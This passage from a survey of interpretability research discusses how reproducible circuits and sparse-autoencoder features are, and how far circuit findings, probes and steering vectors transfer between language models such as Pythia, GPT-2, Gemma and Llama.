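If a search returns different circuits for different inputs, the model may use different mechanisms for them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C". They divided the tokens into four groups by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group.

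The researchers used ACDC, an automated method that goes through a model's connections and removes those that hardly affect the output. They ran it three times for each of the five groups in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between groups, and those for rare tokens tended to be larger, but further tests showed that the models copy rare and common tokens in the same way. Connections that appeared in only one group's circuit also improved copying in the other groups. The connections that most groups shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Copying still worked when Makou and colleagues swapped internal activations between groups.

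Repeated searches within one group also returned different circuits that did the same job, probably because the method removes connections one after another. In the four-unit network above, a search that removes unit 1 first can then remove unit 2, leaving units 3 and 4, while a search that removes unit 3 first can then remove unit 4, leaving units 1 and 2. Small differences in the inputs can change which connection looks least important and so change the final circuit.

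Makou and colleagues compare this to biological degeneracy and cite Edelman and Gally. The comparison fits backup heads better, because those are separate structures that can do similar work. Most of these copying circuits share a nearly sufficient core and differ in connections that the model can do without. They differ less from each other than two circuits with a 4.1% overlap do. The two studies examined different tasks, but their results are compatible, because ordinary searches may keep returning versions of one mechanism even if nearly separate circuits also exist.

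The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit contains two, the test also includes the other 98, which the search had rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised measured accuracy by up to 0.85 points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

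They recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is sensible when the runs share a core set of connections. But if three searches return three circuits that don't overlap, no connection appears in most runs and the combined circuit is empty. Golowasch and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they averaged neurons that worked in different ways.

### Circuits that recur but aren't specific

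A circuit can also be reliable without revealing much about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched five models for circuits on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the indirect-object task. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and kept the parts that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and once with individual feed-forward neurons.

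To check whether a circuit was specific to its task, they ablated it and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks:

| Measure | Heads and layers, EAP-IG | Heads and layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's common circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
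| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

RelP is another fast alternative to patching. With both methods, circuits of heads and layers were similar from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task. Circuits of neurons were specific to a task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In an exploratory test on one model, circuits of autoencoder features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

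The large components may recur because every task needs them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward layers. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. If two models use such general components, a high overlap between their circuits doesn't show that they solve a particular task the same way.

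The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task in the same model had an overlap of 0.23. Part of this gap arises because the methods tend to select different kinds of components. In the two Gemma models, for example, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were feed-forward layers. Two research groups using different methods could therefore report very different circuits for the same model.

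### Retraining autoencoders on one model

Training a sparse autoencoder also involves random choices. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose matched the autoencoders' features one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The shared fraction was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 features and 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B.

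Training more autoencoders on Pythia reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. These features tended to be harder to interpret than shared ones, but they weren't just noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another autoencoder was active on short fragments inside longer words.

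Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different training method. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older method gives more agreement. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave a more optimistic interpretation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They proposed that a model's activations are sums of a few features from one fixed list. If so, an autoencoder too small for the whole list should learn the most common features, and larger ones should learn these plus rarer ones. They tested this on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single list of numbers. They mainly compared autoencoders of different sizes,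 but also retrained three of them with a second random seed.

| Autoencoders trained on | Features in each | Share that match across two seeds | Number that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,856 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | about 13,800 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% | about 39,000 |

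The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test, and their model performs a different task. Within their results, though, larger autoencoders find more features that match and more that don't, and the share that match falls.

This fits the idea of a fixed list. So does the finding that 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature Gemini autoencoder had a match in all five larger autoencoders. More common features were also more likely to persist. Still, the theory guarantees agreement only for features that are common compared with everything the autoencoder leaves out, so it allows almost any amount of disagreement about the rest. Paulo and Belrose found a less clear relationship with frequency. The most frequently active features were shared by all nine autoencoders and the rarest by none, but many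 unshared features were active more often than typical shared ones.

Some features may fail to match because the autoencoders divide the same space differently. Suppose that one autoencoder learns three perpendicular directions, $u$, $v$ and $w$, and another learns

$$\frac{2u+2v-w}{3},\qquad \frac{-u+2v+2w}{3},\qquad \frac{2u-v+2w}{3}$$

These directions are also perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the autoencoders count as sharing none of the three features.

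*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reproduced this effect in artificial data with known features, where the autoencoders recovered the right space but divided it into different features with each seed. In language models, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. So two autoencoders with a match rate of 30% can share more than 30% of the information that matters for the model's predictions.

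### Comparing models against a repeat-analysis baseline

When two models seem to differ, some of the difference may come from the analysis. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis on each model and count only the disagreement that exceeds the disagreement between repeats. If $M_{AB}$ is the average mismatch between analyses of models A and B, and $M_{AA}$ and $M_{BB}$ are the average mismatches between repeated analyses of each, the excess is

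$$M_{AB}-\frac{M_{AA}+M_{BB}}{2}$$

In the earlier comparison of Pythia and Mamba, features from two Pythia seeds fell 0.24 short of a perfect correlation, but features from two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model fell 0.19 short. If two autoencoders trained on the other seed would also fall 0.19 short, only 0.05 of the 0.24 is due to the difference between the two models.

Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) made a similar check in the crab. They found that gene activity was similar in the two PD neurons of one animal but differed between animals. Measurement error can't explain this pattern, because it would have affected both comparisons.

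Repeated searches of one model have to vary everything that might differ between the analyses of two models. If one group uses EAP-IG on model A and another uses RelP on model B, an overlap of 0.23 between their circuits is no evidence that the models differ, because Li and Subramani found the same overlap within single models. The spread of overlaps among the repeated searches matters as well as the average. If those overlaps range from 0.45 to 0.65, an overlap of 0.50 between two models is within the normal range.

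Agreement between circuits also has to be compared with a baseline. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks in the same model, so a similar overlap between two models may reflect only components used for many tasks.

Some comparisons between seeds are less affected by this problem because they don't depend on a search or a trained autoencoder. Trott directly measured how much each head attends to the previous token, and repeating that measurement on the same model and text gives the same result. The locations of previous-token heads therefore differ across Pythia seeds because the models themselves differ.

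## What carries over from one model to another, 2024 to 2026

Most researchers find a circuit in one model and want to know what it tells them about others, such as a later checkpoint of the same training run, a copy trained from another seed, a larger model or one with a different architecture. The Pythia results partly answer this for copies trained from other seeds. Previous-token heads form on nearly the same schedule in every seed but not always in the same layer, and heads in the middle layers are the hardest to match.

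### Heads change while the algorithm stays

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. The models had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and each had 154 checkpoints. The study covered four tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a pear to" | "Anna" |
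| Later year | "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number from 33 to 99 |
| Gendered pronoun | "Paul is a wonderful cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The letters on the desk" | "are" |

For each task and checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues ran EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. Models of different sizes developed the relevant heads after training on similar amounts of text. Most had induction heads soon after two billion tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between two and eight billion.

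Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role toward the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it on. The model's performance stayed about the same through these changes.

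The researchers first worked out how the final Pythia-160M solves the indirect-object task, to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. Much as in GPT-2 small, induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. Copy-suppression heads help with the last step by lowering the score of "Tom".

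They then measured how much each step mattered at other checkpoints and in larger models. If ablating every head that feeds the name movers cut Anna's lead over Tom by 2, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads cut it by 1.2, the S-inhibition step would score 60%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even when heads exchanged roles.

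A researcher who has analyzed one checkpoint can therefore expect the description of this algorithm to hold at later ones, but the list of heads may not. The evidence that the algorithm stays constant is incomplete, because if a step scores 60%, the other 40% of the effect comes from elsewhere and could change unnoticed. Tigges and colleagues also chose the heads anew at each checkpoint by testing for the expected behavior, a method better suited to confirming a known algorithm than to discovering a new one.

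Larger models used much the same algorithm, with some additions. Their circuits included duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the same word and were absent from the circuit in Pythia-160M. Larger models' circuits also generally had more components.

The study traced the algorithm for only one of the four tasks, and all the models came from one family with the same training data. Tigges and colleagues expect that results could differ on harder tasks, which could allow more algorithms. Their comparison with GPT-2 shows that a finding from one family may not hold in another. In GPT-2, copy-suppression heads hurt performance on the indirect-object task by lowering the score of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

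### Comparing algorithms before interpreting them

Tigges and colleagues had to know the algorithm before they could look for it elsewhere. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first writing it down. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares whole sets of implementations, so it doesn't depend on choosing one of the many circuits that may be valid in a model.

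Nobody can list every implementation, so the procedure creates a sample. It changes or ablates components outside a model's circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. To compare models A and B, it does the following:

1. It draws two variants of A and one of B, and measures how well a linear transformation can convert the activations of one variant into those of another.
2. It records whether the first variant of A is closer to the other variant of A than to the variant of B.
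3. It makes the same comparison starting from B.
4. It repeats all this $n$ times and counts the comparisons, $s$, in which the variant from the same model was closer.

The result is the congruity of the two models:

$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If A and B use the same algorithm, their variants should be hard to tell apart, so the variant from the same model is closer about half the time. With ten rounds and 20 comparisons, $s$ is then about 10 and congruity is about 1. If the variant from the same model is closer all 20 times, congruity is 0.

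Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known algorithms, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Transformers that implemented the same algorithm had high congruity, although their architectures and weights differed. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

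Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. They counted Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as equivalent and concluded that interpreting the smaller model would be enough.

This conclusion is too strong. Models in one family also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A better test would compare two models from one family that are known to use different algorithms. The procedure also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit in both models, so it could save researchers the work of interpreting the larger model's circuit but not of finding it.

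Sun and Toneva also prove what similar activations can and cannot establish. Let $D$ be the distance between the two sets of implementations, and $d$ the distance between the two models' activations. Under certain conditions,

$$\frac{d-e}{L+1}\;\le\; D\;\le\;\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d+e+2\omega$$

Here $e$ combines the difference between the models' outputs with the error from summarizing each model by its activations, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering parts of the circuit from those activations. $L$ measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the activations. Each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

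If $d=5$, $e=1$ and $L=1$, then $D$ is at least 2, so a large difference in activations is evidence of different algorithms. If instead $d$ is only 0.1 and both errors are zero, but each $\kappa$ is 1, the theorem guarantees only that $D$ is at most 2.1. A vague interpretation, such as "the model finds the right name", can be implemented in very different ways, so its $\kappa$ is large. Similar activations therefore support a shared interpretation only if the interpretation is specific.

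### Roles that fail on another prompt

If a researcher wants to carry a head's role to another model, the role should at least hold across prompts in the original one. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and dates. The study moved activations between prompts within a model, not between models. It distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head:

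- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages one kind of task more than others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's activations what the prompt asks for.
- **Repair:** restoring the head's original activations undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** copying the activations into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating a group of five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt reversed 82% of this drop. Researchers would usually accept this as good evidence that the head helps with time arithmetic.

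Quirke then copied the head's activations from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But it rose even more, by 1.338, when the two prompts asked for the same operation, so the head was evidently carrying general information about the prompt.

Eight heads or groups of heads in Quirke's main comparison passed the tests of necessity, decodability and repair, but none passed the transfer test. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task type, and it may miss some real effects. A known function vector raised Qwen's success rate on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A failed transfer might therefore mean that the new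 prompt's instruction was stronger.

Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract, using three seeds. All three copies learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation in a compact form that was easy to move to another prompt. A transfer test that succeeds in one seed may therefore fail in another.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

Researchers can sometimes transfer probes and steering vectors from one model to another without knowing either model's circuits. A probe is a direction in activation space used to detect whether a concept, such as positive sentiment, is present. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behavior.

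Two models have different activation spaces, so the direction needs translating. Researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix $M_{A\to B}$ that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and another, $M_{B\to A}$, for the reverse. A steering vector $v$ from A becomes $M_{A\to B}\,v$ in B. A probe $w$ gives an activation $h_A$ the score $w^{\top}h_A$. To use it in B, they estimate $h_A$ from B's activation $h_B$, which gives

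$$w^{\top}(M_{B\to A}\,h_B)=(M_{B\to A}^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B$$

so the probe's direction in B is $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w$. If the map is a pure rotation, both rules give the same direction.

Probes and steering vectors transfer fairly well between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a probe from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. It also used steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to change the response language of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, but sparse autoencoders needed additional training after they were moved. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

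Steering vectors usually work less well after being translated from one model to another. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors translated by a rotation scored on average 5.6 points lower on a measure of faithfulness than vectors computed in the target model itself. Vectors translated by linear regression did worse and gave less consistent results.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, make the broadest case for reuse. They tested 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. From one model to another, they moved probes for sentiment and correctness and a "refusal direction", which they tested by adding and ablating it. Success depended on the texts used to fit the map between models, and a score for how well those texts covered the relevant activations correlated with success over more than 16,000 runs. They conclude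 that researchers can reuse findings with only a few unlabeled prompts.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering directions work after being translated from one model to another. They used one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts. They measured a probe by the probability that it scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. If the target model's own probe achieves 0.97 and the translated probe 0.90, the translated probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the performance above chance.

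| Concept | Performance kept by probes | Effect kept by steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81% to 91% | 44% to 93% |
| Whether the model lacks a correct answer | 89% to 96% | 30% to 79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors did in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this advantage comes from the measure, because the target models' own probes scored close to the maximum. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and were ahead in nine comparisons. The maps predicted activations less accurately for texts about the concepts than for neutral texts, which may explain some of the loss in steering. By the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, so the results suggest, but don't establish, that probes generally transfer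 better than steering vectors.

Even within one model, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered the model, so a researcher who successfully transfers a probe to another model still has to test whether it can steer that model. These results are compatible with the prediction in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that tools based on activations will transfer better than tools based on weights. But a probe that works in two models shows only that both represent the concept. They may compute or use it with different circuits.

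### Does every important model need its own analysis?

*Zoom In* described a future in which researchers have to study a few important models separately because findings don't carry over. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) argues that we may be in that position. It found that models with different architectures, each with about one billion parameters, used different circuits for the same composed tasks. If this also holds above 70 billion parameters, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, but that is a large extrapolation because the study examined only final checkpoints of small models. The paper also suggests that some regularities may hold for a class of models even when the specific circuits don't.

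*What, Where, and How* (2026) gives a more limited example from models that write code. The layers that represent the structure of code came early in a DeepSeek model and late in a Qwen model, so a researcher who relied on the location found in one would look in the wrong layers of the other. Barez and colleagues expect detailed findings to transfer more readily if models share representations than if they share only algorithms, in which case even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to the next.

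Researchers usually reply that automated tools can make it practical to analyze each model separately. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) searched for circuits in models from several families on two tasks, with only the model's name changed in the code. All 12 searches finished. Circuits from repeated searches of the same model had an average overlap of 0.80 to 0.92, and every circuit outperformed a random one of the same size.

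The toolkit's quality checks gave conflicting results, however. For Pythia-1.4B on the indirect-object task, the circuit scored 0.914 on a test that patches activations but 0.542 on one that ablates everything outside the circuit. The 12 circuits look equally good if patching is the only test, but the searches in Gemma look like failures when judged by ablation alone. Automation therefore makes it easy to find a candidate circuit in a new model, but someone still has to determine whether it is a good explanation.

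Trott accepts that automation would reduce the need to guess about models nobody has examined. But he replies that researchers would still need a theory of which findings generalize, to explain what makes two models alike and help make sense of thousands of automated results. A finding from an earlier model also gives researchers a specific prediction to test in the next one, which is a stricter standard than asking whether an automated search returns something plausible.

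### From Pythia-160M to Pythia-2.8B

Suppose that a researcher has analyzed the indirect-object circuit in the final Pythia-160M and wants to make claims about Pythia-2.8B. Each claim needs a different check:

| Finding in Pythia-160M | Expectation for Pythia-2.8B | Check in Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers "Anna" to "Tom" | Probably the same | Run the prompts, including reworded ones |
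| Name movers and S-inhibition heads do much of the work | Probably the same | Test every head for these behaviors and ablate those that pass |
| S-inhibition heads steer the name movers | Probably the same | Patch the path between the two groups |
| A particular head is a name mover | None | Search all the heads |
| Duplicate-token heads play no part | None | Search for additional components |
| Ablating one name mover has a certain effect | None | Ablate heads singly and in groups, because backups may take over |
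| A probe detects which name is repeated | Plausible | Translate the probe and test it on labeled prompts |

Tigges and colleagues have already done several of these checks. Pythia-2.8B has the expected types of head, connected as expected, but it also uses duplicate-token heads, so the larger model might still detect the repeated name if the researcher ablated only the induction heads. Claims that something is absent are especially risky to carry over to larger models, because larger models tend to have larger circuits.

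Finding many corresponding components in two models would not establish that they share an algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a study in which GPT-2 medium used 78% of the same attention heads for two different tasks, the indirect-object task and one about colored objects. Testing the connections between heads would give better evidence, and repeating the analysis of each model would show how much the results vary by chance.

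The researcher would have similar expectations for another seed of Pythia-160M, and could also predict fairly well when the heads form. Expectations for GPT-2 would be weaker. The researcher could still look for name movers in GPT-2, but would be wrong to expect copy-suppression heads to help.

### From two models to a population

Testing a claim on Pythia-2.8B alone doesn't show that it holds for language models in general. Neuroscientists face the same problem with individual animals, so many study a population of working models. As in the work on the crab's stomach, they ask which properties the models share and which differences predict how the models respond to stress.

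*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) applied a similar approach to 270 transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. The researchers tested the models on new kinds of strings to determine which rule each had learned. The models clustered around a few systematic rules. With so many models, the researchers could distinguish structures that a rule requires from structures that merely tend to accompany it. The effect of an ablation on familiar strings only weakly predicted its effect on new ones, so they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from a single model tested on familiar data.

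The number of models tested limits what a researcher can conclude. If a share $p$ of all seeds would develop a circuit, the chance of finding it in every one of $n$ randomly chosen seeds is $p^n$. For $p=0.72$ and $n=9$, this is about 5%. So even if a circuit appears in all nine Pythia seeds, more than a quarter of the seeds that researchers could have trained could still lack it. If it appeared in all of 50 seeds, that share would fall to about 6%.

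Researchers who study large models usually have to compare models from different developers, which differ in size, data and architecture at once. Trott also points out that the available models are not a representative sample, because developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. A circuit may appear in all of them because transformers tend to learn it, or because the developers made similar choices.
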